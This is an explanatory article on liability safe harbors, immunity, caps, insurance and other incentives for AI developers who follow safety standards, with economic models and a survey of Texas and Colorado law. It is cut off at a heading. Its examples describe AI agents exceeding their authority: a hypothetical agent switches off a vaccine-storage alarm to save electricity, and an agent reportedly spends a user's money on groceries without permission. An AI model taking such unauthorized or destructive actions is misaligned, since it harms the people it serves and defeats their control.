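# Safe harbors and positive incentives for AI developers who meet safety standards

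## What is a safe harbor, and what other rewards can be offered for AI safety?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. Under US copyright law, for example, a website that promptly takes down infringing files when the owner complains generally owes no damages for having hosted them. In AI policy, the party is usually a developer, meaning a company that builds AI systems, and the condition is that it follows some safety standard or submits to an outside audit. Governments can also reward safe practice in other ways, such as supervised trials under relaxed rules, preference in public contracts, and access to computing power, data or money.

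The case for rewards starts from doubt that ordinary pressures will make AI companies build safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that three such pressures (market forces, liability law and regulation) appear weaker for AI than for other industries. Buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and testing takes time that a company racing to be first may not want to spend. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, sorts the possible responses by their relation to liability. The stick is the ordinary lawsuit, the carrot is immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and the net is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault. The carrot depends on the stick, because immunity is worth to a developer roughly what the lawsuits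 would have cost.

### How someone harmed by an AI system would sue

In a hypothetical case, a cold-storage warehouse runs its refrigeration with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. A manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. One night it switches off a temperature alarm that keeps restarting the compressors, and $4 million of vaccines spoil. The drug distributor that owns the vaccines sues the agent's developer. The developer had fully complied with a published safety standard. The standard did not require testing whether an agent would disable alarms, though one rival developer ran such tests.

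The distributor's most obvious claim is negligence. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Duty is easy to show here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, with or without a contract. Duty is much harder to show when the loss is only financial or emotional. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, that customer would have no claim against the developer.

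Whether a developer has a legal duty is also disputed when a user commits the violence. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to throw out a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no legal duty to warn anyone.

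To show breach, the distributor would point to the missing alarm test, but most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs in egregious cases will usually find enough to reach a jury, though the expense and uncertainty of looking lower the settlements they can get and may deter some from suing. Causation can also be hard to prove, since a model developer, an app maker and a customer may all have contributed to the harm. If the warehouse itself sued, the manager's loose instruction could count against it. Haykel counts five US jurisdictions where a plaintiff even one percent at fault recovers nothing, and 33 states that bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

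The distributor could also try a product liability claim, which depends on the condition of the product instead of the maker's conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the plaintiff must generally prove that a product the defendant sold had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. In Pennsylvania, for example, a design is defective if its danger is unknowable and unacceptable to an ordinary consumer, or if a reasonable person would conclude that the probability and seriousness of harm outweigh the cost of precautions.

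Whether software counts as a "product" under product liability law remains unsettled, and many courts have historically held that it does not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit against the maker of a character chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about design features, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not claims about what the chatbot expressed. The parties settled before trial. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court would not extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

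The courts should provide more answers soon. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm, the National Law Review reported. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. But the Congressional Research Service noted in August that suits over health-related AI, including chatbot cases, were mostly at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits. Developers who ask for protection are therefore seeking it against a risk that nobody can yet estimate well.

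### Why following the rules does not settle the matter

The vaccine developer might argue that it followed its industry's custom. Custom is persuasive evidence of what is reasonable, but an industry cannot set its own legal standard. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by Judge Learned Hand (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York sailed into a gale, and two barges sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the only receivers aboard were the captains' own, and they were not working. Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, writing that "Courts must in the end say what is required" because a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device.

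Courts treat government rules in much the same way. Breaking a safety rule hurts a defendant much more than following it helps. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of state law by the American Law Institute, someone who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under section 4(b) of the institute's separate volume on product liability, a court may consider compliance with a safety regulation when deciding whether a product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a finding of defect. In negligence cases, according to Keenan, Graham and Berglund's *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a jury can typically weigh compliance and still decide that reasonable conduct called for more. For AI, Van der Merwe and colleagues write that compliance is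 by default evidence of reasonable care, "not a safe harbor from liability."

Compliance can count for even less in some states. Justice Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, upheld a $2.5 million Pennsylvania verdict for a man who fell through a collapsing scaffold. The defense expert had reported that the scaffold met federal and industry standards, but the jury never heard this because Pennsylvania excludes such evidence in strict product liability cases. The manufacturer complained that few other states have this rule, which seems right.

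Geistfeld (2023) offers a rationale for the general reluctance, arguing that the doctrines on statutory violation, compliance and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) all depend on whether the rule rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. The statute Hand considered required ships to carry radio transmitters for summoning help, so it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver for forecasts. Likewise, a safety standard that doesn't cover alarms has no bearing on the claim in the vaccine case.

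### From evidence to immunity

A legislature can change this default by a little or a lot. With no statute, compliance with the standard is evidence of care. The developer's lawyers show the jury the standard and the paperwork, and the distributor's lawyers show the jury the rival's alarm tests. If the jury sides with the distributor, the developer owes the full $4 million.

One step up is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the distributor disproves it. By itself this adds little, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, and the rival's tests might well be enough to rebut the presumption. It matters more if the statute demands unusually strong proof to rebut it, or if the developer would otherwise have had to prove its own care. Presumptions can also work against developers. Haykel suggests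 presuming the developer liable when a plaintiff traces an injury to an agent's departure from published best practice.

An affirmative defense defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, ordinarily by showing that it is more likely true than not. Here the developer would have to prove that it actually followed the standard. If it does, a complete defense of this kind ends the case, even if every juror thinks the alarm test was an obvious precaution. The dispute becomes about whether the developer complied rather than whether it was careful, and the distributor's lawyers can still question engineers and read internal documents about compliance. These defenses are not always labeled accurately. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 offered an affirmative defense for certified AI systems, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described it as "civil immunity".

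A liability cap is harder to rank because its value depends on the size of the claim. Under a $1 million cap, if the distributor proves carelessness, it collects $1 million and bears the other $3 million itself. The cap does nothing for a developer facing a claim below the limit, who would much rather have a complete defense. But against a claim in the billions, it could be worth more than anything short of immunity, because it can apply even when the developer failed to comply and has no defense left. Shipping law has long let owners ask a court to limit what they owe after an accident, as the tug owner did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

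Immunity is the strongest protection because it defeats a claim even if the defendant was careless. It can also end a suit early. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) notes that technology companies typically invoke Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online platforms from liability for content they host, in a motion to dismiss. An equivalent rule for AI would end the distributor's suit at that stage, probably before its lawyers had read any internal emails about alarms. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise against immunity that broad for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and leave open whether a conditional shield would be wise. The conditional shield in the RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, would cover only claims over errors that occur when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the product, and only while the developer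 publishes detailed documentation and avoids reckless or fraudulent conduct. It would not protect the vaccine developer, because a warehouse manager is not a licensed professional.

Preemption can have a similar effect without rewarding anyone for safety. The Congressional Research Service describes suits against Medicare insurers accused of using an unreliable AI model to deny care. Two federal courts held that the Medicare statute displaced the patients' claims under state consumer-protection law, though other claims, such as breach of contract, survived.

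All of these protections apply to private lawsuits. Developers also face fines and orders from governments, and protection against one kind of action may not work against the other. If a state attorney general sought to fine the vaccine developer under an AI statute, a safe harbor in that statute could cancel the fine without affecting the $4 million suit. The AI laws that Colorado passed in 2024 and Texas passed in 2025 protect against actions by the attorney general. The European Union's presumption of conformity also applies to government enforcement. Regulators presume that a product meeting an official harmonised standard meets the legal requirements covered by that standard.

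### Rewards other than legal protection

RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists safe harbors and regulatory sandboxes among six tools for aligning innovation with public safety. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator waives some rules or suspends penalties for a limited time. Although somebody still has to pay for them, sandboxes and the other rewards below are easier to defend politically because they can leave an injured person's right to sue intact.

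| Reward | Who gives it | What it costs the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Trial under relaxed rules (sandbox) | A regulator | Staff time, and the risk of harm that the waived rule would have prevented |
| Preference in public contracts | Government agencies as buyers | Fewer eligible bidders and possibly higher prices |
| Computing power and data | Public computing centers and agencies that hold data | Hardware and electricity, less capacity for other users, and some privacy risk |
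| Money (grants, prizes, tax credits) | Legislatures and funding agencies | Public funds, some of them spent on work the developer would have done anyway |
| Cheaper insurance | Private insurers | Premium income, which the insurer recovers if claims fall |

Cheaper insurance is the one reward here that needs no public money. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a premium due now may influence a company more reliably than a speculative future lawsuit, provided insurers can and will monitor the company. But a developer with immunity from lawsuits has little reason to buy liability insurance, so a generous safe harbor can remove the incentive that a lower premium provides.

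### What counts as a standard

Any reward needs criteria for earning it. These often come from a process standard, which sets out how a company should organize its work. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups its advice under four functions: "govern" (who is responsible for what), "map" (where the system will run and whom it could hurt), "measure" (testing and tracking the risks), and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, turns similar ideas into requirements for a company's management system, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. NIST issues no such certificate for its framework. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for a model.

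A disclosure duty, such as the documentation condition in the RISE Act, requires the developer to publish or report certain facts. California's and New York's 2025 laws on frontier models combine a duty to report incidents with a requirement to have safety frameworks. An outcome standard would instead set a measured result that the developer must achieve, such as an agent disabling a safety alarm in fewer than one in 100,000 simulated shifts.

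The vaccine developer could satisfy a process standard by holding the right meetings and recording the right risks, without ever running the alarm test. It could satisfy a disclosure duty by publishing that it had not run the test. Only the outcome standard would force it to run the test, and that standard is the hardest to write. Haykel stresses that the science of AI reliability is immature, and gives an example from February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorized purchases. A process audit might have recorded those safeguards as present, and an outcome test would have caught the failure only if its designers had anticipated grocery shopping.

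## When would a reward make a developer safer?

Relief from lawsuits can make some developers more careful and others less so, depending mostly on how much they stood to lose in court and how much care the legislature demands in exchange.

In an invented example, an AI system might cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm to other people. Its developer can take no care, which costs nothing and leaves a 2 percent chance of the accident. It can take standard care, meaning everything a published safety standard requires, which costs $40 million and leaves a 1 percent chance. Or it can take high care, which costs $80 million and leaves a 0.3 percent chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that the developer is strictly liable, meaning it owes damages for any harm its system causes, however careful it was.

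Each option costs society the price of the care plus the expected harm, which is the chance of the accident multiplied by $10 billion. High care costs the least, at $110 million ($80 million for care and $30 million in expected harm), compared with $140 million for standard care and $200 million for no care. A large developer that could pay the full $10 billion faces the same costs, so it chooses high care without any reward.

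### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

A small developer has only $3 billion in assets. A court could order it to pay $10 billion, but the victims could collect at most $3 billion. Its expected costs are therefore $60 million with no care, $70 million with standard care and $89 million with high care, so it takes no care.

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. This person will take too little care and engage in risky activities that make sense only because somebody else bears most of the loss. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

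The small AI developer counts only thirty cents of every dollar of harm. Standard care would cost it $40 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, but the developer would save only $30 million. "Small" here means small relative to the harm, so a company with $300 billion would also count only thirty cents on the dollar if its system could do $1 trillion of damage. It would still buy cheap precautions but skip any that cost more than 30 percent of the harm they prevent.

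These sums leave out the customers, staff and reputation a developer would lose after a disaster, and some developers care about more than money. Both are reasons for a developer to take more care than the example predicts.

### What immunity does to each developer

Now suppose the legislature grants immunity to any developer that takes at least standard care. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed such a trade in 2025 for developers that private bodies certify. The table gives each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with its cheapest option in bold.

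| | No care | Standard care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, full liability | 200 | 140 | **110** |
| Small developer, full liability | **60** | 70 | 89 |
| Large developer, immunity on offer | 200 | **40** | 80 |
| Small developer, immunity on offer | 60 | **40** | 80 |

Both developers now choose standard care. The small developer's chance of causing the accident halves, while the large developer's more than triples. After accounting for both harm and the cost of care, society gains $60 million from the small developer's improvement and loses $30 million from the large developer's decline. Immunity is therefore a net benefit with one developer of each kind, but it does net harm if large developers outnumber small ones by more than two to one. It looks like a bad policy if a few very rich companies build the most dangerous systems.

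Because the value of immunity depends on the lawsuits it prevents, it saves the large developer $70 million but the small one only $20 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets gets even less from it. If that developer takes no care, it expects to lose only $20 million in court, so it won't spend $40 million to avoid the risk. Repeating the calculation for other levels of wealth gives four groups:

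| Developer's assets | Care under full liability | Care with immunity on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | None | None |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | None | Standard |
| $4 billion to about $5.7 billion | Standard | Standard |
| Over about $5.7 billion | High | Standard |

Immunity makes developers safer only in the second row. In the third row it pays them for what they already do.

### Who signs up

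A developer that already meets the standard can claim the reward at almost no extra cost, so it has the most reason to join. For example, a developer with $5 billion in assets would take standard care under full liability and expect to pay $90 million in all. With immunity, it would take the same care and pay $40 million.

Fees make the selection stronger. If certification costs $25 million on top of the care itself, the small developer would pay $65 million to join and only $60 million to stay out, so it stays out and takes no care. The large developer joins, because $65 million is much less than the $110 million it paid before, and it drops from high care to standard care. The scheme has now made one developer less careful without making any developer more careful. But members would still have half the outsiders' chance of causing an accident (1 percent against 2 percent), so anyone who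 compared the two groups might well call the scheme a success. A fair test would have to compare each developer's conduct before and after it joined, ideally against similar developers that never got the offer.

### Compliance on paper

So far we have assumed that developers that claim to meet the standard do meet it. Suppose instead that a developer can spend $5 million on convincing paperwork and leave the chance of the accident at 2 percent. If the accident happens, the victims' lawyers expose the sham with probability *d*, in which case the developer loses its immunity.

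For the large developer, the sham costs $5 million plus 2 percent × *d* × $10 billion, or 5 + 200*d* in millions of dollars. Real compliance costs $40 million, so the sham is cheaper whenever *d* is below 17.5 percent. The small developer can lose no more than $3 billion, so its sham costs only 5 + 60*d* and is cheaper than real compliance whenever *d* is below about 58 percent. The small developer, whose behavior most needs to change, is therefore harder to deter from faking compliance.

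If the lawyers have a 40 percent chance of exposing faked compliance, the large developer complies and the small one fakes it. The immunity then lowers the large developer's care from high to standard and leaves the small developer as dangerous as before. If the chance is below 17.5 percent, both developers fake compliance, and the large one goes from the safest option to the most dangerous.

Paper compliance can occur without deliberate fraud. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

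Catching a small developer's sham before an accident works much better than proving it afterward, because the developer can afford a moderate fine. A 10 percent chance of a fine above $350 million would make real compliance cheaper than the sham for both developers, even if nobody could ever prove the sham after an accident. That requires an inspector who can tell real safety work from paperwork, which is difficult in AI.

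### What changes under negligence

American courts mostly judge AI developers by negligence, so a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. The effect of immunity depends on how much care courts would have required without it.

If courts would demand high care, the large developer takes it, pays $80 million and owes no damages. The small developer still takes no care, which costs it $60 million. Immunity for standard care moves both to standard care, as it did under strict liability. If courts would accept standard care as reasonable, both developers choose it even without immunity, because it costs each of them $40 million, less than any other option. Immunity then removes no liability and doesn't change either developer's choice.

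Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability for developers of middling wealth. As Shavell explained, taking care frees a defendant from liability under negligence, but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. In the example, if courts demand high care, a developer needs about $4 billion in assets before it will take that care under negligence, and about $5.7 billion under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite ranking when care costs money, as it does here, but the amounts spent on care in this example are too small compared with the developers' assets to reverse the order.

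These figures also hold only if victims can always prove carelessness. The reward is weaker when the ordinary law is weakly enforced. If victims of a developer that took no care would win only half the time, the small developer expects to lose $30 million and will not spend $40 million on immunity.

### Uncertain standards

Nobody knows how much care a court would demand of an AI developer. The standard analysis of this problem is Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that uncertainty encourages carelessness, because a careless defendant may escape liability. But it can also encourage more care than the law requires, because each extra precaution improves the defendant's chance of avoiding liability altogether.

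In their notation, *x* measures how risky the defendant's conduct is, *B*(*x*) is what the defendant gains from it, *L*(*x*) is the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a court will find that conduct unacceptable. The defendant's expected payoff is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the socially best level of risk, *x*\*, taking slightly more risk changes that payoff at the rate

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

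The first term is the part of the added harm that the defendant expects not to pay for. The second is the added chance of paying for all of the harm. The defendant takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is larger. If courts charge a negligent defendant only for the harm beyond what acceptable conduct would have caused, the second term disappears and uncertainty leads only to too much risk.

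The same forces affect the two AI developers. Suppose courts always clear a developer that took high care and always rule against one that took none, while a developer that took standard care has a 50 percent chance of losing. Standard care then has an expected cost of $90 million for the large developer ($40 million plus half of $100 million), so it chooses high care at $80 million. The small developer chooses standard care, which has an expected cost of $55 million, compared with $60 million for no care. This is a better result than immunity produced. Granting immunity here would lower the large developer's care and leave the small developer's unchanged.

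This good result holds while the chance of losing with standard care is between 40 percent and about 67 percent. Above that range, the small developer gives up on care, and immunity would get it to take care again. Below it, the large developer settles for standard care even without immunity. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care could in principle put the chance of losing within the range, since victims could still rebut it, but no legislature could target that range precisely.

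Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised corporations will accept less advantageous rules as long as the rules are clear. This suggests that a legislature could ask large developers for much more than standard care in return for certainty. In the strict liability example, the large developer would take high care in exchange for immunity, since that would lower its expected cost from $110 million to $80 million. The small developer would refuse, because it would pay at most $60 million without the immunity.

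### How a fixed standard ages

Suppose a new testing tool cuts the cost of high care from $80 million to $45 million. A developer could then prevent $70 million of expected harm by spending $5 million more than the standard requires. The large developer would buy the tool under full liability, but with immunity for standard care it would have no financial reason to, because it would already owe nothing. A safe harbor based on the tugboat industry's customs would likewise have protected the owner in *The T.J. Hooper*.

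A standard can also lose value as AI systems change. If more capable models made the standard's tests less informative, the accident risk under standard care might rise from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The developer's costs would stay at $40 million, but the expected harm would rise by $80 million. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reports that AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent." A safe harbor that relied on NIST's 2023 framework would therefore rest on guidance from before agents became a main product.

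Logue (2010) argues in *Coordinating Sanctions in Torts* that lawsuits should yield to regulation when the regulatory standard is both an efficient minimum and an efficient maximum, so that doing more would be wasteful, and the regulator fully enforces it. If either condition fails, liability is still needed. Few AI safety standards could qualify as an efficient maximum today, and one that did might no longer qualify a year later. Regular updates would help, but the small developer would drop out if an update raised the cost of compliance above $60 million.

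### Caps, insurance duties and mandatory minimums

A partial reward keeps some liability in place, but that may not be enough to make a developer take care. The worst version is an unconditional cap. If the law limited everyone's damages to $3 billion, the large developer would face the same costs as the small one and would also take no care.

A cap that applies only to developers with at least standard care is better, but it is hard to set. Under strict liability, the cap must be below $2 billion to move the small developer from no care to standard care, but above about $5.7 billion to keep the large developer at high care, so no single cap does both. A percentage discount has the same problem, since a 40 percent cut to a $10 billion award is worthless to a company that can pay only $3 billion. Kierans and colleagues suggest that liability caps like those in American nuclear law could attract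 frontier developers to rigorous safety standards. To attract a judgment-proof developer, the cap would have to be well below what the developer could already lose.

Requiring insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly. Suppose the small developer must buy $10 billion of coverage, and the insurer can observe its care and charges a premium equal to the expected harm. The premium is $200 million with no care, $100 million with standard care and $30 million with high care. At each level, the premium plus the cost of care equals the total cost to society, so the developer chooses high care. It can afford the $30 million premium even though it could never pay a $10 billion judgment.

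The duty to insure can reduce care if the insurer cannot observe how much care a developer takes. Shavell proved that a fully insured party will take no care if its premium does not depend on it. The large developer, which had taken high care to protect its own money, would stop taking care. A later article, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compares this duty with a rule that bars anyone below a certain level of wealth. The wealth rule does not weaken anyone's care, but it shuts out some poorer parties whose activities do more good than harm. In AI, it could exclude most startups.

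A government that can make standard care compulsory has a simpler option, which is to require it and still hold developers liable for harm. Under strict liability, the small developer then takes standard care, because $70 million is less than $89 million, and the large developer continues to take high care. This is better than immunity, which also got the small developer to take standard care but led the large one to drop from high care to standard care. Shavell (1984) similarly concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both regulation and liability is generally better, because regulators know too little about risks and some injurers escape paying.

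De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, add that a modest compulsory minimum can sometimes lead a judgment-proof company to do more than the minimum. Suppose that courts apply negligence and demand high care, and that the minimum costs $70 million and leaves a 0.4 percent risk. If the small developer stopped at the minimum, it would expect to pay $82 million ($70 million plus 0.4 percent of $3 billion), so it would rather spend $80 million on high care and owe nothing. They use this reasoning to explain why courts punish violations of safety rules but do not treat compliance as a complete defense. This is a strong argument against immunity wherever a mandate is politically possible, though a reward may be the only way to influence the small developer where a mandate is not.

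### Whether to build the system at all

Immunity also affects which systems developers launch. For example, if standard care costs $40 million and still leaves victims with $100 million of expected harm, an immune developer pays only the $40 million. It will therefore launch a system that is worth $50 million to it, even if the system benefits nobody else and costs society $140 million.

The economic case for a safe harbor is strongest when society needs more launches. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model an industry in which courts sometimes mistake safe companies for unsafe ones. Fear of this keeps some safe companies out of the market. If their products would benefit the public much more than the companies themselves, and the government cannot subsidize the companies, a regulator can help by identifying the safe ones in advance and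 protecting them from suits. Protection should be complete when the public benefit is very large. If the benefit is smaller and the regulator sometimes clears unsafe companies by mistake, the companies it clears should still pay reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think complete protection might suit vaccines and other drugs, but not airplanes.

They leave the judgment-proof problem out of their model and assume that companies capture too little of the value they create. That may be true of a startup with a diagnostic tool for a rare disease. Fear of lawsuits seems less likely to be holding back the most capable general-purpose models, given that Aguirre puts the largest companies' annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Aguirre would tie the reward to the kind of system instead of the developer's procedures. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad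 generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, and developers of more limited and controllable systems would get safe harbors. A developer could then earn protection by building something less dangerous, though regulators would have to decide which systems count as limited and controllable.

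## Which laws already protect AI developers who follow a standard?

A few enacted laws protect AI developers that follow a standard, but the protection is nearly always from government penalties and rarely from lawsuits by injured people. Some also protect deployers, the companies that use an AI system in their own business.

| Provision | Who can use it | What they must follow | What they get | Who has to prove it |
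|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, internal-review defense | Anyone the attorney general sues under the act | A NIST profile or another recognized framework | No liability to the attorney general for violations found by internal review | Not stated |
| Colorado 2024, presumption (repealed) | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | The act's own duties and the attorney general's rules | Presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general | Attorney general must rebut it |
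| Colorado 2024, defense (repealed) | Anyone the attorney general sued under the act | NIST and ISO frameworks, or an equivalent | Complete defense against the attorney general for violations found and fixed | The company |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Suppliers of the chatbots | A safety policy filed with the state | Defense against claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct | The supplier |
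| Utah, AI disclosure | Anyone whose generative AI deals with consumers | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | No enforcement action under the state's disclosure rule | Not stated |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A federal incident-reporting rule that the state has designated | Compliance with California's own incident-reporting rule | Not stated |
| EU, harmonised standards | Developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Official harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity against regulators | Regulators must rebut it |
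| EU, Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models | The Code | An accepted way to show compliance to the European Commission | The developer |

Published summaries of the American laws sometimes differ from the enacted text, in ways that could cost a developer its protection.

### Texas

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there.

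Texas provides a defense in section 552.105(e) of its Business and Commerce Code. A court cannot hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal-review route depends on a safety standard, because it requires the defendant to substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework. Complying with a framework is not a defense by itself, since the defendant must also have found the violation.

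Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary, *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, puts the framework condition at the end of the list, where it seems to apply to all four routes. In the enacted text, the condition applies only to internal reviews, so a company that finds the problem through testing doesn't need a framework.

Suppose a chatbot company's auditors discover that one of its product teams built a system to steer users toward illegal gambling, which would break the act's ban on AI that intentionally encourages crime. If the company substantially complies with the NIST profile, it owes the state nothing. The text does not require the company to have shut the system down, or even to have found the problem before the attorney general did, though a court might well infer such a requirement. The text also does not specify who must prove substantial compliance. A court would probably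 put that burden on the company, because it wants the benefit and has the records.

The example needs a rogue team because most of the act's prohibitions on developers require intent, so a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous chatbot generally does not violate them. The act's other protection, Section 552.105(c), presumes that everyone "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," whether or not they followed a standard. This is puzzling because none of the chapter's prohibitions requires reasonable care. The presumption may be left over from an earlier draft. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* reports that the original bill would have regulated high-risk AI extensively, but lawmakers pared it back.

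The act also gives every company an easier way to avoid a lawsuit. The attorney general must send written notice of a violation and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Companies have this right whether or not they follow the NIST profile, so the profile helps only with violations that a company cannot cure or does not cure in time.

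The penalties for those violations are modest. They are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. At the top rate, a developer would owe the $40 million that standard care cost in the earlier example only after 200 uncurable violations. The act does not specify how to count violations when one system interacts with a million people, so the total could be much higher. A state agency can also suspend a violator's professional license or fine it up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the sanction. A successful defense would prevent these sanctions too.

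### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act offered more protection than Texas's because it imposed a real duty of care. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which influence decisions such as hiring, had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer complied with the section on developers' duties and with the attorney general's rules. Read literally, this is circular, because that section itself requires reasonable care. Legislators presumably meant the documentation and disclosure duties that follow. A developer could qualify for the presumption without following NIST's framework. The framework mattered more for deployers, which had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of NIST's guidance,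 ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar.

The affirmative defense in the same act did depend on outside standards (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). A company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one the attorney general had designated. The rule for deployers' risk programs listed NIST and ISO as alternatives, so a company that followed only NIST might have satisfied that rule but failed to qualify for the defense. The company bore the burden of proof. Both the presumption and the defense applied only in suits by the attorney general.

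No developer ever used either protection, because Colorado repealed the act before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on May 14, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

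The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Developers must still give deployers documentation about intended uses, training data and known limitations. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that developers no longer have a duty of reasonable care and that the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation.

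The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed the presumption and the standards-based defense along with the duty. It provides twice that compliance with the act is not a defense under any other law. The attorney general alone still enforces the act's disclosure and consumer-rights duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to cure a violation where a cure seems possible, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. That exception makes Colorado's cure right less generous than Texas's.

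Colorado law still offers developers one small reward for compliance. The state now voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto someone else, but a developer that supplied the required documentation is exempt from this ban if the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended. For example, an employer might buy software designed to schedule staff training and use it to reject job applicants, who then sue both companies for discrimination. If the sales contract obliges the employer to cover the developer's losses, a developer that supplied the documentation could enforce that clause. The exemption would not affect the applicants' claims.

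### Utah

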